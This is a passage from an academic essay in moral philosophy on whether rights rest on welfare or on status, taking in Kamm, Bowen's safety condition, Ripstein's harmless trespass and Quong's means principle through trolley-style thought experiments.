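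This is a good reply to the claim that we would be more *sovereign* if others could use bystanders to protect us. But Otsuka could drop that word and appeal to control instead. People want control over their own lives, and a right not to be killed gives them very little control if murderers keep ignoring it. We might all have more control if others could override our rights whenever this would reduce the number of violations.

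Burri thinks this worry is basically correct. Having control over your life requires that others actually leave you alone, not only that they have a duty to. So she thinks some rights should give way for the sake of control itself, not only welfare. If you step on a bystander's toes to stop a murderer from killing five people, the five keep control over their lives, and the bystander loses almost none of theirs.

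Burri gives two reasons for thinking that you shouldn't push the man, even though he has only one future to lose. First, if rights partly express what people are entitled to, we can make sense of our judgement that pushing him is wrong, which gives us some reason to trust that judgement. Second, it is plausible in its own right that we shouldn't do certain things to people, to some extent regardless of the consequences. Someone who doubts our judgement about the bridge won't find the first reason very convincing. The second is better, but people who think you should push the man will probably deny it.

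### Whether inviolability is a benefit

Kamm says that being inviolable is good for us because it means we are important beings to whom others owe respect. This sounds like the claim that Daniel has his rights because they make his life go better, which is a version of the welfare view that Kamm wants to avoid.

If the benefit were the reason for our rights, it would have to be very large. Suppose you know you are one of the six people in the trolley case, but not which one. Your chance of dying is five in six if nobody may push the man, and one in six if somebody may and does. Few people who cared only about their own welfare would accept the higher risk in order to be inviolable. The reply that we enjoy our status all our lives fails here, as it did with the surgeon, because it doesn't explain why you shouldn't save the five once the trolley is on its way.

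Kamm can call high status a benefit without making welfare the ground of rights. In the passage about equal treatment, she says that a person's right comes from their nature, even if having that nature is in their interest. It may be very good for a woman to be a king's eldest child, but that isn't what makes her the eldest. Similarly, being inviolable might improve our lives without that being why we are inviolable.

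A violation doesn't take this benefit away, just as it doesn't take away the normative interests that Owens describes. Daniel could lose it only if the moral facts about him were different, for example if he had attacked somebody. On Burri's view, wrongfully attacking someone lowers the attacker's status, not the victim's.

So Kamm can't say that Daniel lost more than Ruth because the stranger took away some of his status. She can say that the stranger failed to treat him as his status required, which gives him a complaint even though it isn't a loss. But Ruth has the same status. To show why Daniel's complaint is stronger, Kamm has to explain which ways of harming people conflict with their inviolability, and the fact that people are inviolable isn't enough to explain that.

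### Dignity and rights without a deeper ground

Raz explains rights in terms of interests, and Burri explains them in terms of rational agency. Zylberman (2025), in *Dignity and Rights*, rejects the assumption that we must explain dignity or rights in terms of something more basic. On Zylberman's account, both are fundamental, and neither can be fully understood without the other. Zylberman argues that many familiar problems for theories in this area arise because philosophers try to reduce dignity and rights to something else.

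Zylberman holds that dignity and rights exist before any convention, but also that they are dispositions, which others make actual by recognising them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a slave has dignity and rights even in a society where nobody recognises them, though others should. This suggests that Daniel kept his dignity, but the stranger withheld the recognition it called for. We could describe this as a failure in how the two were related, without having to find a further loss in Daniel's life.

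One objection is that we learn little if Daniel has rights because he has dignity and has dignity because he has rights. Zylberman can reply that some things come in pairs. Nobody can be a husband without having a spouse, and we don't explain either role by reducing it to the other. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain why Daniel's right should take priority over the burglar's profit. We can know that dignity and rights belong together without knowing how strong a competing interest must be to override them.

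Pallikkathayil is also dissatisfied with interest theories, but for a different reason. If I think of you only as someone with interests, I may treat you very well, but I still see you as available for me to use, if only to promote your own good. Rights require a different attitude. For example, when a friend asks me for a lift to the airport, I don't normally consider stealing my neighbour's car, because I don't think of it as mine to use.

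Pallikkathayil therefore proposes what she calls Action Theory, which holds that A has a claim-right against B to an object if and only if B has a duty to make or leave it available for A's potential actions. The "object" can be almost anything A might act with, including A's body, a library computer during A's time slot, or a ride B has promised. Daniel has a right to his finger because the stranger has a duty to leave it for him to act with.

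An interest theorist could accept all of this. People have a strong interest in deciding what to do with their own bodies, and that interest might be the reason for the duty. Pallikkathayil grants that Action Theory leaves open whether respect for persons, the holder's interests or even the greatest total happiness justifies the duty. So the theory explains what rights are without arguing that they rest on status. It rules out an interest theory only if that theory allows rights to anything other than having something available for one's actions.

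Pallikkathayil's approach also raises a problem for Kamm. Great paintings may call for reverence because of the kind of things they are, but they have no right to it. If Daniel's inviolability consisted only in how his nature calls for others to respond to him, it would be unclear why he has rights and the Book of Kells doesn't. Pallikkathayil answers that Daniel acts in the same world as the rest of us, so we have to ask what we should leave him to act with. Kamm could agree, since she already traces people's inviolability to their having a rational will.

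This leaves open how strong Daniel's right is. Pallikkathayil says that you must leave my apple on my plate for me to eat or throw away, but that you may be permitted to snatch it if I am about to poison someone with it. She doubts that any duty of this kind is unlimited, but Action Theory doesn't specify the limits. To find them, we would have to ask what justifies the duty, and Raz and Kamm disagree about that.

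## Wrongs that do no harm

If Pallikkathayil is right, other people must let you decide whether your bed is slept in or left empty, so a stranger may not use it even when you don't need it. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) imagines entering your home while you are at the office, without damaging the lock. He naps in your bed, wearing his own hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and he is too light to wear out the mattress. Suppose he leaves everything as he found it and you never find out. You are no worse off than if he had slept at home, but almost everyone thinks he has wronged you.

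If they are right, people can treat us badly without harming us. Examples of harm without bad treatment, such as Lazar's avalanche, are easier to find, so the nap example would complete the case that each can occur without the other.

Ripstein argues against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. He thinks it misses a familiar class of wrongs. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", which he takes from Mill's own remark that each individual is sovereign over their body and mind. But someone who bases rights on welfare can still reply that some harmless acts could easily have done harm, and Bowen uses this fact to explain several harmless wrongs.

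### Danger without damage

Two of Bowen's cases have come up already. In Plane Crash, a spiteful attendant keeps a passenger off a doomed flight. In Roulette, a woman plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, and no bullet fires. In a third case, Hitmen, a killer shoots her victim dead. A second killer, who admires the first, secretly follows her on every job, hoping to finish off anyone she fails to kill. If the first killer hadn't fired, the second would have shot the victim at once.

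The attendant's spite leaves the passenger much better off, and the housemate's life goes exactly as it would have anyway. The victim in Hitmen loses her life, but on the standard account the first killer didn't harm her, because she would have died in any case. Bowen thinks the passenger and the housemate would feel wronged, not merely think that somebody had acted wrongly. Surely anyone in the victim's position would feel the same. In all these cases, though, what the other person did could have made a difference to something important. The owner of the bed, by contrast, was never in any danger and lost only control over who slept in it.

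If harm determined the strength of a right, the victim's right not to be shot would have no strength. Bowen wants to avoid this conclusion without rejecting the standard account of harm, and considers two other responses before offering a third.

One response is to look for some respect in which the victim is worse off, even if she isn't worse off overall. The passenger is inconvenienced by missing her flight, and perhaps that is enough to give her a right. But this doesn't help with the Hitmen case. If the second killer would have fired the moment the first one failed, the first shot took nothing from the victim that she would otherwise have kept.

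The other is to ask what happens in normal circumstances. Planes normally land safely, so keeping people off them normally leaves them worse off. But the second killer is normally there too, because she follows the first on every job. We could say that killers in general don't normally work this way, but they would in a case Bowen imagines, where assassination agencies start sending everyone out in pairs. Factories are a more realistic example. They tend to cluster near cheap land and a river to dump waste in. If the waste from one factory is enough to make the neighbours ill, each owner can say that the neighbours would normally have been ill anyway. It would be perverse if people lost their right against pollution because polluters usually come in groups.

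### The safety condition

Bowen's own solution uses an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole, and another is balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither moves, but a breath of wind would knock the second one off, so only the first is safe. Bowen thinks rights should keep our welfare safe in this sense, so others must avoid both harming us and acting in ways that could easily have harmed us.

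On the resulting safety condition, you have a right that someone not do something only if doing it could easily leave you worse off, by enough to put that person under a duty. More exactly, the condition is met if the act makes you sufficiently worse off in at least one nearby outcome where the person does it than you are in at least one nearby outcome where they don't. Nearby outcomes include what actually happens and what could easily have happened instead.

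In Roulette, suppose the revolver has six chambers and one bullet. The shooter spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and hits an empty chamber. The housemate is as well off as she would have been if the shooter had left the gun in a drawer. But the same spin and pull could easily have fired the bullet and killed her, and she would then have lost the rest of her life. That possible loss is easily enough to put the shooter under a duty, whichever chamber comes up.

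| Case | What happened, compared with what would otherwise have happened | The comparison that reveals a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plane Crash | Missing the flight, compared with dying in the crash | Missing the flight, compared with landing safely |
| Hitmen | Death from the first killer's bullet, compared with death from the second's | Death from the first killer's bullet, compared with survival because neither fires |
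| Roulette | Survival after the game, compared with survival without it | Death in the game, compared with survival without it |

Bowen likes the condition partly because it removes an objectionable kind of luck. Without it, whether the shooter violated her housemate's right would depend on where the cylinder happened to stop. The condition also fits the reason for having an interest theory. If other people's welfare is important enough to put us under duties, it is presumably important enough that we should take care not to put it at risk.

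Bowen doesn't believe that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, although that view would give the same result. Bowen also doesn't want rights to depend on the evidence available to others. If they did, you would have no right against an act that the best evidence suggests is harmless but that will in fact injure you.

This makes the shooter's state of mind less important than it perhaps should be. Suppose the revolver's firing pin rusted away years ago, but the shooter doesn't know. The gun couldn't easily have gone off, so the housemate was safe and the condition isn't met. The housemate would still be furious when she found out. Her complaint seems very similar whether or not the gun worked, which counts against saying that the shooter acted wickedly without violating anyone's right. If so, the danger explains only part of her complaint, and she also objects to living with someone who was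 willing to kill her for fun.

### Doomed victims and unwanted rights

Bowen considers the objection that some harms are too certain to happen anyway. Suppose a hundred more killers are waiting, unknown to the first, and each will shoot if the one before fails. David Lewis measured how far a possible outcome is from the actual one partly by how many small miracles it would take to bring it about. One small miracle might stop a single backup killer, but saving this victim would take about a hundred. It therefore seems that she could not easily have survived, and so she seems to have no right that the first killer not shoot her.

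Bowen suggests that a hundred failures of the same kind may not be much more remote than one. That might deal with the killers, but not with a victim who would otherwise have been killed by a falling boulder, or by lightning if the boulder had missed. Bowen's alternative is to ask whether her survival is a *relevant* possibility instead of a close one. It plainly seems relevant, but it is hard to say why without assuming that she has the right. Bowen answers that her right may depend on how she fares in the relevant outcomes even if we can't tell which ones those are until we know what her rights are. This is coherent, but it would mean that we couldn't use the relevant outcomes to settle a disagreement about whether somebody has a right.

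Finally, Bowen considers accepting that someone who really is doomed may have no right that we refrain from adding one more cause of her death. I find this very hard to believe, because it would mean that people could remove her right against being murdered by adding more murderers. Bowen suggests that when people work together, the victim may have a right against the group. But this would not cover a hundred killers who have never heard of one another, since they are hardly a group.

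The condition may also give us too many rights. The passenger's plane did crash, so letting her board would have left her far worse off than refusing her. Does she have a right that the attendant refuse her? Or suppose a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious, with a burst aneurysm, and will almost certainly die without a major operation. There is a small chance that the bleeding would stop by itself, in which case the operation would be unnecessary. It would be absurd if this gave the patient a right that the surgeon not operate.

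Bowen excludes the miracle by considering only outcomes that the laws of nature allow. A great deal has to go wrong for a plane to crash, so a crash is rarely a close possibility, and we rarely have even an apparent right to stay on the ground. Even if the plane crashes, an attendant who lets a passenger on board doesn't cause her death. This reply seems the best, though Bowen admits that defending it fully would require a theory of causation.

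Bowen also points out that the safety condition is only a necessary condition for having a right, so there can be other conditions. Perhaps a harm is more likely to give us a right against an act if the other person intends the harm, or does it rather than merely allowing it. An attendant who waves a passenger through neither intends nor does the harm. Intention and doing may matter in this way, but to include them is to appeal to something besides welfare. If we can have a right against one person and not another because only one of them intends to harm us, then our rights depend partly on how other people treat us and not only on what we could easily lose.

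### Whether danger explains the nap

The safety condition probably covers most intruders, and it may seem to cover the nap too. Strangers who let themselves into houses can easily break a vase, leave a tap running or meet the owner on the stairs.

But Ripstein's intruder is extraordinarily careful, and we can make harm even less likely. Suppose you are on another continent, he has taken a hundred such naps without incident, and he touches nothing but the bed. Then there is no nearby outcome in which he leaves you worse off, so by the safety condition you have no right that he stay out. Bowen tentatively suggests that possible losses may stop mattering once we know they won't happen, since few of us would pay much to avoid a danger we knew was merely hypothetical. If so, the possibility of damage would not count against an intruder who knew he would do none.

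We can test the explanation by gradually reducing the danger. If the shooter's revolver had a million chambers instead of six, her game would be more like driving past her housemate's window, which also carries a tiny risk of killing the housemate. The game would still be nasty, but the part of the complaint that came from the danger would be nearly gone. Making the nap safer, however, hardly changes the complaint. You would be a little relieved to hear how careful he was, but you would still object to his being in your bed.

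Bowen could reasonably reply that the condition is meant only for rights against harm, which are all that Bowen sets out to explain. Your right against the nap would then need a different explanation. Lazar's appeal to an interest in exclusive control might supply one, but it faces the same circularity objection as the welfarist account of trespass.

### Rules that serve interests, and breaches that don't harm them

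Healey thinks we don't need to find a loss to explain why a harmless act wrongs someone. We need one only if we accept what Owens calls the injury hypothesis, that an act wrongs you by going against some interest of yours. Owens also rejects this hypothesis, but Healey argues that we can reject it without appealing to Owens's normative interests.

Healey thinks the injury hypothesis assumes a kind of consequentialism about wrongs, since it implies that nobody can wrong you without causing a certain bad effect. He illustrates an alternative with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Your interests matter in choosing those principles. You could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers use your bed whenever they liked, because you have an interest in privacy and in running your own life.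 So you can legitimately expect strangers to keep out, and one who violates this expectation wrongs you, even if he doesn't set back your interests on that occasion.

Interest theorists such as Kramer accept something similar, since they require only that a duty usually benefit people in the right-holder's position. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, repeats Kramer's example of a son who has a duty to send his mother money every month. She still has a right to the payments even though they make her less independent and she becomes an alcoholic. If he stopped sending them, he might infringe her right while improving her life.

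But suppose someone proposes a narrower principle: strangers may use your bed only if they are sure to leave no trace and you will never find out. It is less obvious why you could reasonably reject this one, since no nap it allowed would harm you. I think you could reject it because the permission itself would harm you. If everyone knew that such naps were allowed, you could never be confident that nobody had been in your bedroom, and many people would overestimate their ability to go undetected. Everyone would bear these burdens all the time, while intruders would gain only some sleep. Kamm also thinks that the permission matters rather than the violation, but on this account the permission is bad because of what it would do to our lives.

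This seems the most promising way for an interest theorist to explain the nap. It also means harmless wrongs don't refute the idea that rights rest on welfare. Someone could accept separate occurrence, because the intruder wronged you without harming you, and still deny separate ground, because the rule he broke exists to protect your welfare.

Gardner makes a similar argument about property in *Ripstein on Private Authority*. In a later book, Ripstein describes rights over our bodies and property as a form of authority over other people. For example, others must do as you say about your bed just because you say it. Gardner replies that this authority still needs a justification, and that we may find one by looking at the whole system. Owners do many stupid things, such as leaving good homes empty. But a system that lets them decide may lead to less waste and cruelty overall than any alternative,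 and if it stops doing so, we have a reason to change it. So you can have the final say over your bed even though the justification for giving you that say is how well the system works.

That is plausible for beds but less so for fingers. Daniel's authority over his own hand doesn't seem to depend on whether people generally make better use of hands when each person controls their own. Gardner allows that acting freely can matter more than acting wisely, which would be a better reason for leaving Daniel in charge of his hand. But anyone who relies on this reason has to say whether Daniel's freedom matters only because it is good for him.

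Tadros (2011) thinks that neither harm nor sovereignty alone settles what the law may forbid. Suppose a man wants to give a kidney to a stranger, and his brother locks him in a cellar until the chance has passed. The brother may have left him better off, so a rule against harm does not easily explain why the law should forbid this. Sovereignty does. But a law based on sovereignty alone could protect people from harm only when the harm also interferes with their sovereignty, and Tadros finds this especially unattractive for people who lack the capacity to be sovereign. He also finds it odd that Ripstein thinks touching an unconscious person takes over her powers, since a person in a coma has no power to do anything.

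The case of the severely disabled woman with a coat on her arm is a problem for using the nap as a model for every harmless wrong. We can say that the intruder ignored the bed owner's decisions, but this woman has never been able to make such decisions. Either the care worker wrongs her in some other way, or sovereignty was not the whole explanation to begin with.

### When one person suffers the harm and another the disrespect

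The nap involves disrespect without harm. Cruft's *Human Rights, Human Agency and Respect* gives an example in which the harm and the disrespect fall mainly on different people. Suppose I promise you that I will care for your father, and then I don't. He may go without meals, while you are merely upset. Yet my breach seems more obviously disrespectful to you, because you agreed to the promise for what you took to be good reasons, and I have disregarded your will. Your father may not even know that I promised anything.

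This is useful because harmless cases can leave us wondering whether we have overlooked some tiny harm. Here the harms are plain, and the person who is harmed less seems to have the stronger complaint of disrespect. If disrespect depended only on how much harm someone does, we would expect the person who is harmed more to have the stronger complaint.

A welfarist can answer that being let down is a loss of its own, and that you suffered it while your father didn't. Your loss is also easy to underestimate, because you relied on me and might otherwise have hired a nurse. So suppose instead that a neighbour happens to look in every day and cares for your father better than I would have, and neither of you ever learns that I stayed away. Then my breach harmed nobody, but you still seem to have a complaint against me that your father lacks. Owens would call this a bare wronging, while Riedener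 and Schwind would probably look for some reason I had to help for your sake. The example doesn't easily support the view that the complaint belongs to whoever stood to lose most.

Cruft also discusses a peeping Tom whom nobody notices. The philosopher James Griffin thinks human rights protect people's ability to choose and pursue a worthwhile life, and he holds that such a voyeur doesn't interfere with his victim's ability to do so. Griffin would still give the victim a right against him, because a right against all voyeurs best protects people from the ones they would notice. As in the argument about beds, the rule has a purpose that this particular breach doesn't frustrate.

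Cruft finds Griffin's explanation too indirect. On his view, if the voyeur should know that his victim would reasonably object, he fails to respect her as someone who can respond to reasons, even though she never gets the chance to object. This is closer to what most victims would say than the complaint that he had weakened a useful rule. But it matters why the objection is reasonable. Cruft explains the wrong of an undetected sexual assault partly by saying that the attacker imposes something bad on the victim, to which the victim would *therefore* reasonably object. If an objection is reasonable only when it responds to something bad for the victim, we still have to identify a loss. Otherwise, we need to know what else can make an objection reasonable, especially when someone objects only to a stranger's having slept in their bed.

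### Wrongs over trivial interests

The interests discussed so far, such as life and privacy, are important ones. In *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights*, Fornaroli (2025) asks how breaching a right can wrong someone when the interest behind it is trivial, or at least too slight to create a duty by itself. In an imaginary country called Scandia, every citizen has a legal right to receive, at eighteen, enough money to live on comfortably for life. Suppose the state pays everyone except one young woman. Most people would say it has wronged her.

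Morality doesn't require countries to make their eighteen-year-olds rich, and a country that doesn't is not at fault in the way a country that permits torture is. So her interest in a life of comfort can't explain the wrong by itself. In Patriarchia, another invented country, husbands have an exclusive legal right to manage the household's money, but hardly anyone thinks a wife wrongs her husband by spending some of it without his permission. If the law could make an interest weightier merely by calling something a right, which Fornaroli calls "moral magic", it should do so in Patriarchia too.

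The young woman's expectation of the money doesn't seem to explain why the state wronged her. The local shopkeeper may have expected her to spend some of it in his shop, but the state doesn't seem to have wronged him in the same way. Fornaroli makes a similar point with a child who promises a dying father to give his fossil collection to a friend. The friend hears about the promise and clears a space in his living room. If the child then keeps the fossils, the wrong to the father seems different in kind from any wrong to the friend, although by then only the friend was expecting anything.

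Owens's normative interests don't explain the wrong either, because a single breach leaves them intact. Fornaroli adds that if enough people trespassed, the practice of property might collapse, but that would be a loss to everyone who relied on it, so it wouldn't explain why the person who walked across your land wronged you in particular.

The same question arises about the rule against napping in other people's beds. We all benefit from the rule, so why does an intruder who naps in your bed wrong only you? Healey can say that he defied your expectation, because the rule required him to keep out of your bedroom. This identifies you as the victim, but it doesn't show that he injured you morally rather than breached a useful convention in a case involving your bed.

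Fornaroli suggests looking at the institutions that grant rights instead of at rights in general. A society of equals gives some people more rights than others only for reasons compatible with everyone's equal standing, and it balances different groups' interests fairly. Respecting someone's rights in such a society shows that you take their equality seriously. The law there also protects some of your own trivial interests. If you enjoy that protection but ignore another person's right because the interest behind it is trivial, you wrong them, on this account, by acting as if your interests counted for more.

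This would explain the difference between the two countries, provided that Scandia is otherwise fair. The official who withholds the young woman's money treats her as less than an equal, but the wife in Patriarchia doesn't treat her husband that way, because his right never expressed equality. No actual country is fully a society of equals. In one that comes close, Fornaroli thinks we should generally treat breaches of legal rights as wrongs to their holders, except when the rights themselves violate equality, as with the seats reserved for bishops in the House of Lords.

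I think this is a good account of rights that exist only because a society created them, but it is less helpful with rights we have anyway. Fornaroli regards these as the easy case, because they protect important interests, and someone who ignores such an interest shows too little concern for the person who has it. But the man in the hairnet thought about the owner's interests more carefully than most invited guests do, and the stranger who gently lifted Daniel's hand may have been just as considerate. They ignored the fact that the bed and the hand weren't theirs to use.

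The fairness of the surrounding society doesn't seem to explain Daniel's complaint either. Suppose a feudal lord has a legal right that his peasants bow to him. One peasant finds the lord asleep, doesn't bow, and uses the lord's finger to open a gate. The lord has no moral complaint about the missing bow, but he has the same complaint as Daniel about the use of his finger.

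## Being used as a means

Daniel and the sleeping lord share the complaint that somebody used them. Kant's Formula of Humanity seems to explain it. Kant tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes). If treating people merely as means is wrong whatever it does to their welfare, the relational interest is a separate ground of rights.

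The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time and hardly anyone minds. Waiters use customers to earn tips, for example, and customers use waiters to get their dinner. People can also push someone around without using them. On one account in the encyclopedia, you use someone only if you do something to or with them for a purpose, and intend their presence or participation to help you achieve it. Suppose an usher at a concert shoves a spectator aside to grab a child who is slipping through the balcony railing. The usher would have preferred the spectator not to be there, so the spectator was in the way, like Ruth, and not a means, like Daniel.

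People often use others innocently for purposes the others can't share, so that alone can't make a use wrong. In an example from Kerstein (2009), *Treating Others Merely as Means*, you try to win a tennis tournament by defeating your opponent. He can hardly share that aim, but you do him no wrong by playing well. Yet Kant says that a man who borrows money on a false promise uses the lender merely as a means because the lender can't share his purpose.

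### The transplant and the trolley

The trolley and transplant cases that Thomson discusses help to isolate what is wrong with using a person as a means. In one, a bystander can turn a trolley onto a side track, and in the other, a surgeon can take a healthy person's organs. Either act would result in one death instead of five, but most people would allow only the first. Thomson later decided that the bystander shouldn't turn the trolley either, which would leave no difference between the cases to explain, but few people have agreed with her.

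The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's will. Defenders of the doctrine think only the first could be justified.

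However, the surgeon can deny intending any harm. He needs the organs, not the death, and would be glad if the patient survived without them. Daniel's stranger could likewise say that he wanted a key and had no objection to Daniel keeping all ten fingers.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) avoids this problem by asking what the agent intends to do with the victim, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. The surgeon deliberately involves the patient in saving the five, and the patient dies as a result. The bystander doesn't involve the man on the side track in saving the five, and could save them just as well if the track were empty. Quinn calls the first kind of agency direct and the second indirect. He thinks direct agency takes a larger benefit to justify because, in addition to the harm, it involves a morally offensive presumption that the victim is "available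 for one's purposes". Direct agency can still be permissible, but on this view the patient's right is more stringent than the right of the man on the track.

Perhaps not everyone who uses a person makes this presumption. Suppose a child is dying behind Daniel's gate, and the lock opens only to a drop of Daniel's blood. You prick his finger while he sleeps, knowing that he has a right against it, and apologise when he wakes. You needn't have thought of him as existing for your purposes, any more than if you had stepped on his foot while rushing to the child.

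Quinn could answer that the presumption is something that would have to be true for your act to be permissible. You may prick Daniel's finger only if his body is, within limits, available for saving children, whereas you may tread on his foot as long as he isn't entitled to block your way. This version is better because it concerns Daniel's standing rather than your state of mind. But we still need a reason to think being available to others is worse than having to give way to them.

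Reibetanz (1998) argues against tracing the wrong to the agent's reasons, because people can do permissible things for the very reasons that Quinn finds objectionable. Suppose a bystander doesn't care about the five, but turns the trolley to get a kidney for his sick brother from the man on the side track. His reasons are no better than the surgeon's, but it would be strange to say that he must therefore let the five die.

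Using someone as a means doesn't always seem to make an act worse. Suppose one driver runs over a man lying in the road because she is late for work. Another has weak brakes and steers over a man so that his body will slow the car before a bend where the paint might get scratched. Both drivers have committed murder, and it seems pedantic to add that the second murder is worse. But this is weak evidence against Quinn, because neither driver has anything close to a justification, and a difference in stringency would affect what is permissible only when enough was at stake to justify one act but not the other.

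*Rethinking the Party Case (2019)* focuses on the victim's rights instead of the agent's plan. Its title refers to a case of Kamm's in which someone throws a party only because the guests will feel indebted and clean the house. The host doesn't seem to wrong the guests, and Kamm thinks this is because the host foresees their help but doesn't intend it. The article considers variants, including some in which the host does intend it, and concludes that whether the host wrongs the guests depends on which rights they have independently.

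### Quong's means principle

In *The Morality of Defensive Force*, Quong (2020) makes those independent rights part of the means principle itself. He argues that it is wrong to harm someone in pursuit of an objective if this involves using their body, or anything else over which they have a rightful prior claim, unless they have consented to the harm or have a duty to suffer it. If Daniel had hired the killer who was chasing the stranger, for example, he might well have a duty to give up a finger.

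Quong also tests whether an act uses someone by asking whether it could succeed if that person and their rightful property were absent. Turning the trolley would still work if the side track were empty, but the surgeon can't do the transplants without the person whose organs are taken. The test separates Ruth from Daniel in the same way. It doesn't depend on intentions, so the bystander who wants the kidneys may turn the trolley, as long as the five would have survived with no one on the side track.

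The principle is important to Quong because he thinks people may give their own lives extra weight, even against the lives of innocent people. The means principle limits this permission, which would otherwise let a person in danger do terrible things to anyone nearby. The stranger in Ruth's building may perhaps give his own life enough weight to justify slamming the door, but the stranger in Daniel's building may not save himself by taking somebody else's finger.

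Quong includes property in the principle because of a pair of cases about drowning. In the first, Albert and Betty are in the open sea, and the only thing afloat is a piece of driftwood that will support one of them. Albert swims faster and gets there first, so Betty drowns. In the second, there is no driftwood, but Betty is wearing a life jacket that she bought with her fair share of resources. Albert pulls it off her and survives, and she drowns. Quong thinks Albert does nothing wrong in the first case, but in the second commits the same kind of wrong as someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley.

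In *Treating People as Tools* (2016), Ramakrishnan challenged an earlier version of Quong's test with this case. Waldo has enough medicine to cure either Archibald, whose infection is unusually severe, or five other patients. Archibald has collapsed in the doorway to the five, and his legs are holding open a door that Waldo couldn't otherwise get through. Waldo couldn't save the five if Archibald were absent, so by the test, saving them would count as using Archibald. But surely Waldo may step over Archibald's legs and treat the five. Quong replies that Waldo doesn't harm Archibald but only fails to save him, and the principle covers failures to save only when the victim has a right to be rescued or a right to the resources. If Waldo were Archibald's bodyguard and had sworn to protect him, saving the five would be wrong.

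### Whether use depends on prior rights

The life jacket also shows why Quong's principle may not support a separate ground. In both versions, Albert takes something that would have kept Betty alive. He uses her as a means only in the second, because only the jacket is hers. So we have to know what belongs to Betty before we can tell whether anyone has used her. Quong accepts this. He thinks that principles of justice determine what each person is entitled to control, and that the means principle then protects it.

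Kantians who try to define "merely as a means" often end up relying on rights or duties in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes young men lost on a mountain who secretly follow an experienced hiker down because they are too embarrassed to let him notice them. They use his knowledge and prevent him from deciding whether to help, which on one reading of Kant is enough to make their conduct wrong. One way to avoid this result is to add that the hiker must have a right to make that decision. But then we can't use the idea of treating people merely as means to explain what rights they have. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, thinks philosophers have relied too heavily on the example of the false promise, where the duty happens to depend on consent. On Fahmy's account, you use someone merely as a means when you use them in a way that breaches any duty you owe them.

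This suits the welfarist. If Raz is right that people have rights over their bodies because such rights serve their well-being, then using Daniel's finger is wrong because it breaches a right that exists for his welfare. His interest in not being used would be real, but it would have the same ground as his interest in not being robbed.

That may be the right account of the stranger who harmlessly lifts Daniel's hand. The means principle covers only harmful use, so Daniel's complaint must rest on his right over his hand. But prior rights can't explain the difference between Daniel and Ruth when each loses a finger, because each has the same right over their own finger. Nor can they explain the difference between the patient and the man on the side track, who have the same right to life. Something must make breaching a person's right by using them worse than breaching it in another, equally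 harmful way.

Quong argues that we give people control over a fair share of the world so that its usefulness to others doesn't count as a reason to use it without their consent. The stranger who cut off Daniel's finger treated its usefulness as a reason to do so, while the stranger who slammed the door on Ruth had no use for her finger.

A welfarist could accept this and say that such independence is extremely good for people. But Ruth lost as much control over her finger as Daniel did over his, so the welfarist can't explain the difference by how much independence each lost. A more plausible explanation would compare the effects of permitting each kind of act. Somebody could use a healthy person's body on any day of that person's life, but most of us will never stand on a side track. If surgeons could take our organs whenever doing so would save more lives, we would all be afraid of hospitals,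 but nobody is afraid because turning trolleys is permitted.

This is a good reason for a law against involuntary transplants, but it doesn't fit our judgement about the cases very well. Imagine a mining town where trolleys run away every week, but the hospital sees a patient who needs an organ only once a century. People there would have much more to fear from permission to turn trolleys than from permission to take organs. Yet hardly anyone in the town would conclude that the surgeon may operate and the bystander must leave the switch alone. The welfarist can reply that their judgements formed in a world like ours and haven't adjusted to the town's conditions. That may be true, but the people in the town would probably say that the surgeon was wrong to treat someone's body as his to use.

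### Parry's three challenges

Parry (2023), in *The Scope of the Means Principle*, argues that Quong has the order of explanation wrong, or at least that it doesn't run only from rights to being used. If Parry is right, we sometimes need to know whether someone would be used before we can tell what rights that person has. The interest in not being used couldn't then derive merely from some prior right.

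The first challenge concerns failures to rescue. A trolley is about to paralyse five people. Billy has slipped on the ice and is sliding onto the track, where the trolley will paralyse him but his body will slow it enough to save the five. Sarah could easily catch him. She decides not to, so that the trolley will hit him and the five will escape. Parry thinks this is as bad as pushing Billy onto the track.

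On Quong's view it is wrong only if Billy has a right to be rescued, and Parry can't see what would give him one. Suppose instead that there are two trolleys, one heading for the five and the other for Timmy, who has also slipped. Sarah can stop only one, and she saves the five. Nobody thinks she has infringed a right of Timmy's. People who justifiably infringe a right usually owe compensation, but she owes him none. It would also be permissible for her to save five people instead of four, or a hundred instead of ninety-nine, though it seems wrong to kill four people to save five. Such a small gain doesn't normally justify infringing rights, so Timmy apparently had no right to be rescued once the five needed help.

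Billy's claim to rescue also competes with the claims of five others. If their need cancels Timmy's right, it should cancel Billy's too, unless it matters that Sarah would be using Billy. Using him might make her conduct wrong even though he has no right to be rescued, or it might give him that right. Quong can't accept either explanation, because he needs the right to explain when using someone is wrong.

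This objection seems strong. Quong could reply that the five don't compete with Billy, since Sarah can rescue them only by letting the trolley hit him, and nobody has a claim to be rescued in that way. But this reply assumes that we shouldn't use people to save others, which is what the right was supposed to explain.

In Parry's second case, Sarah can save Billy only by losing her arm. She has no duty to make this sacrifice, but she starts to reach for him anyway. Then she sees the five people further down the track, and draws back so that Billy's body will stop the trolley. Parry thinks she wrongs him. If she had drawn back to keep her arm, she would have done nothing wrong, though Billy would have been injured just as badly. Sarah makes the same movements in both versions, so a test that ignores her intentions can't distinguish them. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan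 (1994) had already raised a very similar objection to Quinn, who also thought that failing to help counts as wrongful use only if the victim has an independent right to be helped.

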